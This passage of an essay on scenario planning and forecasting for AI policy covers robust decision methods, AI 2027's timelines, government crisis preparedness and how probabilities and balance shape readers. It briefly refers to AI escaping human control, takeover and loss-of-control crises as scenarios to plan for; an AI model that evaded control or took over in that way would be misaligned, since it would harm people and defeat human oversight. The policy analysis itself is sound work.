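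The method can also show which beliefs would justify each side of an argument. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government helped insurers cover losses from very large terrorist attacks. Official forecasters had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without the law Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would choose to cover. The law saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero.

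The analysts still used probabilities here. They began with a specialist firm's estimates of how likely attacks were, then asked how far those estimates could be wrong before the answer changed. The range from 1/6 to 5/7 in the example with three policies serves the same purpose. Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues say their work contributed significantly to the debate. But they are assessing their own influence, and Congress might have renewed the law anyway.

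Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments on how people respond to the scenarios that this kind of search produces. They tested a technique that merges several uncertain factors into one, which can describe a plan's failures more simply and accurately. For instance, low rainfall and dry soil might become a single measure of drought. People preferred the merged descriptions, but mainly when the factors were similar in kind. A measure that merged rainfall with the price of imported water might describe the failures just as well, but it would be hard to interpret.

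The researchers also interviewed experts, who found traditionally written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for weighing and choosing between trade-offs. A narrative like *AI 2027* might therefore be a good way to start a policy discussion but a poor basis for deciding between policies.

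But Parker and colleagues measured what people preferred and found useful, which isn't a reliable guide to what helps them, as the phone and tablet forecasts showed. The fishery experiment by Gong and colleagues is better evidence because it measured choices.

Robustness usually has a price. In the invented example, C falls 20 short of the best policy in both the hopeful and the grim future. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, measured this price with the same kind of polluted lake. They compared three ways of using a computer to search for good plans:

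- searching for the best plans in one reference scenario, then testing them in many others
- repeating the search in several scenarios, chosen because the first plans failed in them
- searching from the start for plans that do well across a large set

The more the search accounted for robustness, the more robust the plans were, but the worse they performed in any single reference scenario. Allowing plans to adapt over time made them more robust but did not reduce this loss of performance. Bartholomew and Kwakkel considered the second method a practical compromise, partly because it needs less computing.

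The second method would also suit someone writing a pair of AI scenarios. They could write one future, decide which policy would work best in it, and then choose a second future in which that policy fails. The pair might not be one hopeful story and one grim one. For a government that has already decided on policy C, the most useful second story may be a dull one in which AI never reaches the milestone.

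### Writing out how a policy would work

Nobody can yet simulate AI and its effects on society as convincingly as RAND simulated a water supply, so writers on AI have had to rely on judgement instead. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, for example, proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each company and government in the story is acting in its own best interests.

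The essay describes several kinds of weakness that this can expose. Some proposals have little content. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI sounds attractive, but its author may find nothing specific to put in the story. Others rely on a poor analogy. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but if AI could do all office work and was quickly learning manual work, it is not clear what they would retrain people for. A plan to beat China to advanced AI may leave out what America should do with its lead.

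Writing a scenario changed the AI Futures Project's priorities. In a draft, America and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. The group then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. A government that hopes to sign such a treaty later may therefore need to fund the research now, which is easy to miss in a one-page case for a treaty.

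The essay's most contestable example is legal liability. The essay argues that a law making developers pay for the harm they cause would do little to help with OpenBrain's decision in *AI 2027* about whether to keep using Agent-4. Supporters of liability could reply that they are more worried about criminals misusing AI, or that they see the law as one measure among many. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, and suggests that supporters write a story in which liability does make a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how much they had to change their usual picture of the future to write it.

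A commenter on the essay objected to the assumption that everyone follows their incentives, since leaders may act out of pride or on a whim. The essay allows for this if a scenario's writer gives the reason. But a scenario in which a president might do anything is a much weaker test of a policy.

This method examines one box at a time in the table of policies and futures. An author has to explain why policy C would yield 80 in the hopeful future, but doesn't find out what C would yield in the others. The AI Futures Project says that passing this test isn't enough. It compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. The client should require a blueprint, but the blueprint alone doesn't earn the firm the contract. The project also warns that authors may become too attached to their own scenario, and recommends policies that would work in many other plausible worlds.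 For that reason, it wants to write more scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

### What a government would need to be able to do

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) begin with many futures and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. They illustrate the danger of preparing for a single future with Britain's influenza planning. An influenza pandemic topped the country's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without having symptoms.

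Their approach, which defence planners already use, has three steps. The first is to build a library of scenarios. The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each kind they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each combination. They wanted the scenarios to be as varied as possible, regardless of how likely each one was. The library has just under thirty scenarios.

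This makes the selection easier to criticise. Twelve of the 15 emergency scenarios in an American set from the 2000s were about terrorism, and the list of capabilities drawn from them was biased towards terrorism too. The selection by Mengesha and colleagues is also biased, because they chose a more severe scenario when several fitted a combination, but readers can see this rule and object to it.

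In the second step, raters assess each government capability against each scenario. A capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to an AI system already in use. The raters judge whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how well the capability would work and how much it would harm others, each on a scale of one to three.

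In the third step, the government chooses a rule for deciding what to build. Mengesha and colleagues suggest five:

- capabilities that help in many futures without serious side effects, which they call "no-regret"
- only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis
- only capabilities that cost the state money and effort but put nobody else at risk
- capabilities with no substitute, which they call "minimax"
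- capabilities that matter in the very worst cases

Two of these names are misleading for anyone who knows the usual decision rules. The "no-regret" score is the share of scenarios in which a capability does acceptably well, so it doesn't compare the capability with the best action in each future. The "minimax" rule doesn't measure the largest loss or regret.

So far, the team has rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The researchers did the rating themselves and don't put much weight on the exact order. In this pilot, most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with coordination inside the government and joint action with other countries close to the top. The rule that counts only decisive measures was the exception. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use came first, meeting the standard in 32 per cent of scenarios, while coordination inside the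 government met it in just 4 per cent.

If this agreement holds up in a fuller study, a government could start preparing while its officials still disagree about probability or caution. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two cheap first steps, which are deciding which institution would lead in each kind of crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators the government could rely on. Policy C needs such preparations. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look for measures that don't depend on how AI develops. They argue that America should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open over winning the race or slowing it down.

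Mengesha and colleagues criticise both of the British government's main ways of thinking about future risks. The official risk assessment requires an estimate of likelihood and leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so it excludes many of the crises that AI might cause. They see the opposite problem in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which explores possible worlds without working out what the government would need to be able to do in them. That description is fair, but the Government Office for Science deliberately left the response to its readers, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that exploring futures may be a necessary first step. They also checked their crises against the five British scenarios and found that each could happen in at least two. However, most could not happen in "Slow Burn", and the crises fit "Take-Off" much better.

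Their method also has the problem of probabilities. It gives every scenario the same weight, so a capability scores well if it helps in many of the scenarios the team included. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the library therefore acts as a hidden set of weights. If they added ten more cyber attack scenarios, the capabilities that help against cyber attacks would rise in the ranking, even if the real risk of an attack hadn't changed. Someone who counts both scenarios in a pair equally is also assigning weights in this way, but to only two futures.

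### Signposts, and what a shared milestone can signal

A government can leave some decisions for later. The California water agency named a signpost, the gap between supply and demand, and set a date for checking it and a threshold for action. Most of the improvement in its plan came from these additions.

A shared capability milestone can be a signpost too. When AI reaches it, the future in which it never does is ruled out. In the invented example, that is the future that makes policy C look bad. Suppose the government starts with the cap, policy B, and switches to C when the milestone arrives. If the milestone never comes, the government gets B's 50. If it does come, the government gets C's 80 or 0, minus k, the loss from starting late. The plan's largest regret is then 20 + k, which is lower than the 70 for keeping the cap permanently as long as k is less than 50.

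Starting late could easily do more harm than starting early. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, raters judged that governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI needed 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes. A government that waited for AI to automate research before hiring people to test it might have nobody ready in time, so it would need an earlier signpost. In *AI 2027*, that signpost could be the arrival of Agent-1, which comes more than a year and a half before the committee's vote.

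People also have to agree that a signpost has been reached. Several AI companies have made "if-then commitments", promises to take certain precautions if their systems show certain dangerous abilities. Mengesha and colleagues note that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a system has crossed one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. A signpost is more useful if the government decides beforehand who will measure it, what result will count, and who must then act.

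To tell which of the two endings is coming, an observer needs an event that happens in only one of them, not a milestone that appears in both. In the "Plateau" pair this event is the result of the large training run, and in *AI 2027* it is the committee's vote. In the race ending, a Canadian minister who waited for the vote would have about two months to prepare before superintelligence arrived.

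## Do scenarios mislead when they carry no probabilities?

Scenarios without probabilities can mislead because readers tend to supply their own. In January 2026 several newspapers treated the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although its authors had thought a later date more likely than not. But published probabilities can also mislead, because they may look more reliable than they are and may lead planners to prepare only for the most likely future. Climate scientists argued about whether to give scenarios probabilities more than twenty years before writers on AI did.

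### Forty scenarios without odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The scenario team produced them by running six computer models with a wide range of assumptions. It assigned them no likelihoods and argued that nobody could. The IPCC thought scenarios suited systems that are "either inherently unpredictable, or that have high scientific uncertainties".

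The following May, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that combating global warming had to begin with an assessment of how likely it was (Schneider, 2001). Nakicenovic, who had led the team that wrote the scenarios, disagreed two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

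Schneider's argument is easiest to appreciate from the position of an official who has to pay for a sea wall and decide how high to build it. The official can't build a different wall for each scenario. If scientists won't say which emissions are likely, the official has to guess, and probably knows less than they do. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) report a more political version of this argument, that without expert estimates, decision-makers will produce their own to suit their politics. One minister could then cite the IPCC in planning for the mildest scenario while another cited it in campaigning on the worst.

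Lempert and colleagues themselves leaned the other way. They accepted that probabilities work well for well-defined problems with good data, such as estimating how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which researchers had done by comparing a model with temperatures since 1856. But researchers have no similar record from which to estimate how economies and technologies will develop over a century, and the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth. Experts also tend to underestimate their own uncertainty, and decision-makers tend to treat a probability curve drawn from experts' guesses as a fact about the world, an error the philosopher A. N. Whitehead called the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness".

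They add that decision-makers find expert probabilities most credible when the numbers fit their own values and priorities. If so, publishing probabilities won't keep politics out of the estimates, because ministers can choose the expert whose numbers they prefer.

Lempert and colleagues still wanted to use probabilities, but only after a search for robust policies. The result might be that policy A beats policy B for anyone who thinks a very sensitive climate is more likely than not. People with quite different beliefs can use a result like this, just as they could use the range of 17 to 71 per cent for testing and emergency capacity.

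Neither side won the debate outright. In *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) later assigned probabilities to the kind of climate change that a United Nations treaty commits governments to prevent. The IPCC observed in its Fourth Assessment Report that probabilities for future economic and climate conditions were becoming more widely available.

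Emissions also depend on what governments choose to do. The odds of a choice are useful to people who can only prepare for it, such as a Canadian minister waiting for an American decision about AI, but they are no use to the president who makes the decision.

### An extreme case becomes the default

The next four emissions pathways that the IPCC relied on had no probabilities either. Each was numbered by the extra heating it would cause by 2100. RCP8.5 had the highest emissions and assumed that the world would burn far more coal. Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new, and journalists often reported the results of studies that used it as what to expect.

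In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that it was misleading to present RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as "business as usual". The scenario was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and it was becoming less plausible as clean energy grew cheaper. Other researchers defended it, partly because total global emissions up to then had stayed close to it.

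A study of what the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 would do to coastlines is sound as a test of a bad case. But calling the scenario "business as usual" misled people by suggesting that it was likely. Rough odds would have made that mistake harder to make, although someone would have had to revise them as coal and solar prices changed.

### How detail makes a story convincing

Readers who judge a scenario's probability for themselves are likely to overestimate it, because the details that make a story feel real also make it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. A conjunction, meaning two or more things being true together, can never be more probable than any one of them.

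Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first, but the great majority ranked it higher.

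When another 88 students ranked the statements by how well Linda fitted them, 85 per cent thought she was most like a feminist, then a feminist bank teller, and least like a bank teller. People asked about probability seem to answer this easier question about resemblance instead. Courses in statistics didn't prevent this. Tversky and Kahneman tested doctoral students in decision science as well as undergraduates, and on average every group ranked the conjunction as more probable than its less likely part.

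Ease of imagination can have the same effect. Students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Other students estimated that the same pages would contain about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

In the experiment closest to scenario reading, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, and gave a higher figure. According to *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on these experiments, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first to mean a suspension without an invasion.

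In the forecasters' defense, the invasion may have reminded the second group of a way relations could break down that the first group had overlooked. Scenario writers hope to do the same for their readers. A reader of *AI 2027* who had never thought about the theft of model weights may reasonably raise their estimate of China catching up. They would still be wrong to think that the theft and China catching up are together more likely than China catching up by any means.

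Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made the error much less often when asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Scenario writers could similarly ask readers how many of a hundred possible futures would contain each event.

### Eight steps at 90 per cent

Suppose a scenario needs eight things to happen, and each has a 90 per cent chance. If they are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance of the whole story is

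0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

A reader who finds every step convincing should still bet against the story as a whole.

But the steps of a good scenario usually depend on one another. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI greatly speeds up AI research. If it does, each step has a 99 per cent chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 54 per cent chance. Every step still has a 90 per cent chance overall, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9. But the chance of all eight is now

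0.8 × 0.99⁸ + 0.2 × 0.54⁸ ≈ 0.74.

If the eight steps always happened together or not at all, the chance would be 90 per cent. It could be lower than 43 per cent if success at one step made another less likely, for instance if a leap in AI's abilities frightened governments into stopping development. The lowest possible chance is 20 per cent, when no two steps ever fail together. To place a scenario in this range, a reader has to estimate how likely each step is given everything that has already happened in the story.

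A scenario can be unlikely to happen as written even when the kind of future it describes is likely. AI could escape human control without the leaked memo or 6–4 vote in the race ending of *AI 2027*, so that exact ending is much less likely than loss of control in general. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detail gives people specific hypotheses to consider, even if each one is unlikely.

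When two scenarios branch from a shared past, their endings together cannot be more probable than that past. If the shared past has a 43 per cent chance, the two endings have at most 43 per cent between them, and the other 57 per cent covers futures that neither scenario describes. If the endings are equally likely, each has at most a 21.5 per cent chance, so a reader who gives each 50 per cent has more than doubled its probability.

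### The year in the title

The most likely year for an event is often earlier than the median date, by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 25 per cent chance of reaching a milestone in 2027, 20 per cent in 2028, 15 per cent in 2029, and 40 per cent spread thinly over all later years. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median falls in 2029, because the total probability is 45 per cent by the end of 2028 and 60 per cent by the end of 2029.

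*AI 2027* depicts a faster timeline than its authors' median forecasts at publication. When the team began its first draft in January 2024, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. By publication in April 2025 it was 2028, and the other authors' medians were later still. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by co-author Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode (the year he considered most likely) and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", in which events move faster than in about four out of five possible futures.

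A footnote on the website mentioned the later median, but many readers missed it. On 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the main page saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

The note didn't prevent several misleading articles two months later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team expected a longer wait, but its headline suggested that a scheduled event had been postponed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which makes a forecaster seem to have changed their mind even if the forecast is the same.

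The forecasts had moved, but by less than the headlines implied. The medians below are for AGI, which the group defines as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (early in the year for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
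| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers mistook a deliberately chosen case for the expected one, as readers of RCP8.5 did. Their mistake is good evidence for Schneider's side. *AI 2027* had a probability distribution, but the story was far more prominent, so readers relied on the year in the title.

### A curve that reached infinity

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a quantitative model, and the main criticism of that model illustrates the opposite danger. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One of their methods used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. It started from 15-minute tasks, which AI completed 80 per cent of the time, and assumed that this length would take 4.5 months to double. In one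 version, each further doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last.

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. An endless series of such doublings takes a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, whatever its starting point. Another reader changed the initial 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder. Each forecaster gave only about 40 per cent of the weight to this version, but the results depended heavily on the 10 per cent figure, and the model included no uncertainty about it.

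The forecasters paid the critic a $500 reward, corrected some mistakes and dropped one of their arguments. They still thought progress could accelerate in roughly this way, because going from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that a flawed model with visible assumptions was better than anything else available. An updated version gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Lifland's own AGI median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections.

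This is the false precision that Lempert and colleagues warned about. Lifland accepted that existing beliefs had probably influenced the choice of parameters to some extent, so readers who took the graphs for measurements were partly looking at the authors' intuitions. But the critic could find the problem only because the authors had published their numbers and code. Critics would have had much less to correct in a story based on the same intuitions but without numbers.

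### From late 2029 to 2027

The forecasts began to shorten again in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

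In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company has an automated coder once it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the forecasts slightly and said they felt somewhat more confident because they had found better ways to estimate the date (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

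Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had to revise their estimates sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI's help, which put it five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

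All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines in the group and gave only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Events with a 4 per cent probability sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated. Lifland and colleagues still concluded that it had been wrong, though they couldn't say with confidence why. A government that had tied its preparations to Kokotajlo's median would have relaxed during 2025 and then had to rush at the end of 2026. It would have done better to ask what it would need to have ready if the median turned out to be three years too late.

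Other people drew different conclusions from the same METR report. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the report is evidence about how quickly AI can automate AI research, but not about whether AI researchers will then find it easy to build systems that excel at everything else. That second step might require data from the outside world that clever programming can't replace. On the other side, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Separate estimates for each step would show what these people disagree about, which a single estimate from each would hide. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project may roughly agree on when AI research will be automated but disagree much more about what follows.

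### Forecasts that depend on a decision

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, advises governments to use forecasts without depending on any particular one (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). It recommends treating them as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for futures that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, especially ones that nobody has prepared for.

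The report gives good reasons to be cautious about the numbers. Few AGI forecasts have reached their target dates, so forecasters have almost no track record. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing a question's wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

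Sarma and colleagues also suggest asking conditional questions about what would happen if somebody made a particular decision. They point out that an official who is told an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

When two scenarios split at a decision, the chance of catastrophe after each option would help readers more than odds on the endings would. In *AI 2027*, the vote to continue leads to extinction and the vote to slow down leads to survival. Suppose the real chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent after a vote to continue and 20 per cent after a vote to slow down. Voting to slow down then reduces the risk by 40 percentage points. If the chance after a vote to slow down is instead 55 per cent, the vote reduces the risk by only 5 points, and the committee should put more effort into addressing other causes of catastrophe.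 An author could write the same two endings in either case.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because governments may be more likely to slow AI down when they have already found something alarming. Catastrophe could then be more common after slowdowns than after decisions to continue, even if slowing down always reduced the risk. Forecasters should therefore estimate the effect of the decision in a specific situation, such as the one facing the committee in October 2027.

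RAND also recommends that governments choose signposts, or developments that would lead them to revise their plans. Its examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, a plan that assumed slow progress would need revising, whatever probabilities anyone had assigned beforehand.

### The budget still has to add up

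The comparison with Taiwan works better for plans than for money. An army can keep a dozen plans at once, but a government can't spend the same money preparing for two different futures.

Suppose a government has £100 million to divide between two programmes. One prepares for AI systems that escape control and is useful only in the grim future. The other helps workers to retrain and is useful only in the hopeful one. In each programme, every doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, so the first million does much more good than the fiftieth. If p is the chance of the grim future, G is the benefit of a doubling in that future, and H is the benefit of a doubling in the hopeful one, the share that should go to the first programme is

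pG ÷ (pG + (1 − p)H).

If G and H are equal, the right share is p. If G is ten times H, a government that puts the grim future at 5 per cent should spend about £34 million on preparing for it, and one that puts it at 50 per cent should spend about £91 million. Reading scenarios can't settle that difference without some view about p. Declining to state the odds doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that splits the money equally when G is ten times H is acting as if the grim future had a chance of about 9 per cent.

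Lempert and colleagues conceded in 2004 that starting from probabilities is probably more useful and more reassuring for decision-makers when there are few chances to hedge against several dangers at once. RAND's advice is therefore good for spending that helps in many futures. For instance, Sarma and colleagues think investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines, and that changes to workforce policy can wait for visible effects on jobs. But a finance ministry can't use RAND's advice to decide how to divide money between programmes that each help in only one future.

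When the possible damage is large enough, as in the earlier example of extinction, even a rough probability can justify a programme. The ministry needs more precise estimates when it can't afford every such programme and has to choose between them.

### Scenarios with odds attached

Some organisations now publish scenarios and probabilities together. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), from Germany, describes three courses that AI could take over 36 months and, in August 2026, gave them these odds:

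- capabilities improve only marginally: 5 per cent
- they continue to improve at about the recent pace: 50 per cent
- progress accelerates: 45 per cent

The three scenarios differ only in the speed of technical progress. Policy, adoption and society's reactions count as consequences of that progress. The scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, so their odds can add up to 100 per cent. *AI 2027* would need a third category, for everything else, before its endings could have odds like these.

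The institute then sorts 33 policy measures by the futures in which they would help. It considers 20 of them worth doing in all three, such as studying which jobs AI affects and building a secure digital identity system. Eight more would help unless progress stalls, so they are labelled 95 per cent, the combined odds of the other two futures. The last five, including emergency taxes and a plan for sudden mass unemployment, would help only if progress accelerates, so they are labelled 45 per cent.

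The odds therefore make little difference to most of the list. A reader who rejected them could still start with 20 measures, and could add another eight by accepting only that progress probably won't stall. The five labelled 45 per cent are harder to decide on. A contingency plan costs little and is worth having at much lower odds, while other preparations might be too expensive even at 45 per cent. Deciding on these five requires an estimate of costs and benefits as well as the odds.

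The institute's forecast will also be hard to score. In 2029, people could easily disagree about whether progress had been "steady but not explosive", as in the second projection, or rapid and compounding, as in the third. A numerical threshold, such as one based on METR's measure of task length, would have separated the two more clearly.

Forecasting questions can be more exact. The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, to write questions about milestones in its two hopeful scenarios. Readers can put a probability on one event without judging the whole story, and each outcome will later count for or against the scenario. But high odds on every milestone wouldn't make the full scenario likely, because eight events that each have a 90 per cent chance may have only a 43 per cent chance of all happening. Foresight also offered $5,000 in prizes for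 the best comments, which rewarded arguments rather than accurate forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has come closest to asking the conditional questions that RAND recommends. In a 2025 study it asked biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their orders.

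An official can weigh the cost of the safeguards against the 1.1 percentage points of risk that the specialists estimate they would remove each year. It will be difficult to find out whether the estimates are right, because even at 1.5 per cent a year such an epidemic would happen only about once in 67 years. One of the study's conditions could be checked sooner. Most of the specialists expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests found that a model had already done so in 2025. Their 1.5 per cent estimate for a hypothetical future had therefore become their estimate of the risk without new safeguards.

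## Do two contrasting futures misstate the range and weight of expert opinion?

A pair of scenarios can misstate the weight of expert opinion by giving equal space to positions with unequal support, and the range by leaving out positions that many experts hold. The best evidence on weight comes from news coverage of climate change and applies only partly to AI scenarios. The problem with range is more serious for a pair like *AI 2027*, because in both of its endings AI automates AI research in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within months. Experts disagree about whether this will happen.

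### How newspapers balanced climate change

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers, published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 articles that dealt with the causes of warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural changes explained all of it. Another 35 per cent mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution. By 2002 the IPCC had repeatedly concluded that humans were having an effect.

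Journalists are expected to report both sides of a dispute, and few have the time or training to check a scientific claim themselves, so the reporters did not necessarily agree with the doubters.

A blog post, Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that the study mixed up the scientific question with the policy question. People who agree that humans are warming the planet can still disagree about a carbon tax, and a newspaper may be right to give both sides of that argument equal space. AI scenarios often combine the two kinds of question as well. Anthropic's *2028*, for example, makes claims about how fast China can catch up and also argues for particular export controls.

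Newspapers have since improved. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, studied 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles on the causes of climate change, 90 per cent were accurate and 150, or about 6 per cent, were falsely balanced. The two studies covered different newspapers, and the later one included letters and editorials, so the fall from 53 to 6 per cent is only a rough measure of the improvement. McAllister and colleagues point out that researchers still often cite the 2004 figures as if they described current coverage.

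### What balance does to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether quoting both sides misleads people even when they know how many experts hold each view. In three online studies, Americans estimated the overall score, from 0 to 100, that a review website had given each of ten unnamed films. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided or lukewarm about the other five. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. One group also read extracts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, and knew that these were the extremes.

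People who read the two extracts distinguished slightly less between the good films and the mediocre ones. In the first study, average scores for the two kinds of film differed by 35.4 points without the extracts and 34.3 with them. In the third, where people had to rate each extract before scoring the film, the difference fell from 35.1 points to 30.5. Koehler suggests that balance could do more harm in ordinary news, where quotations attract more attention than background figures.

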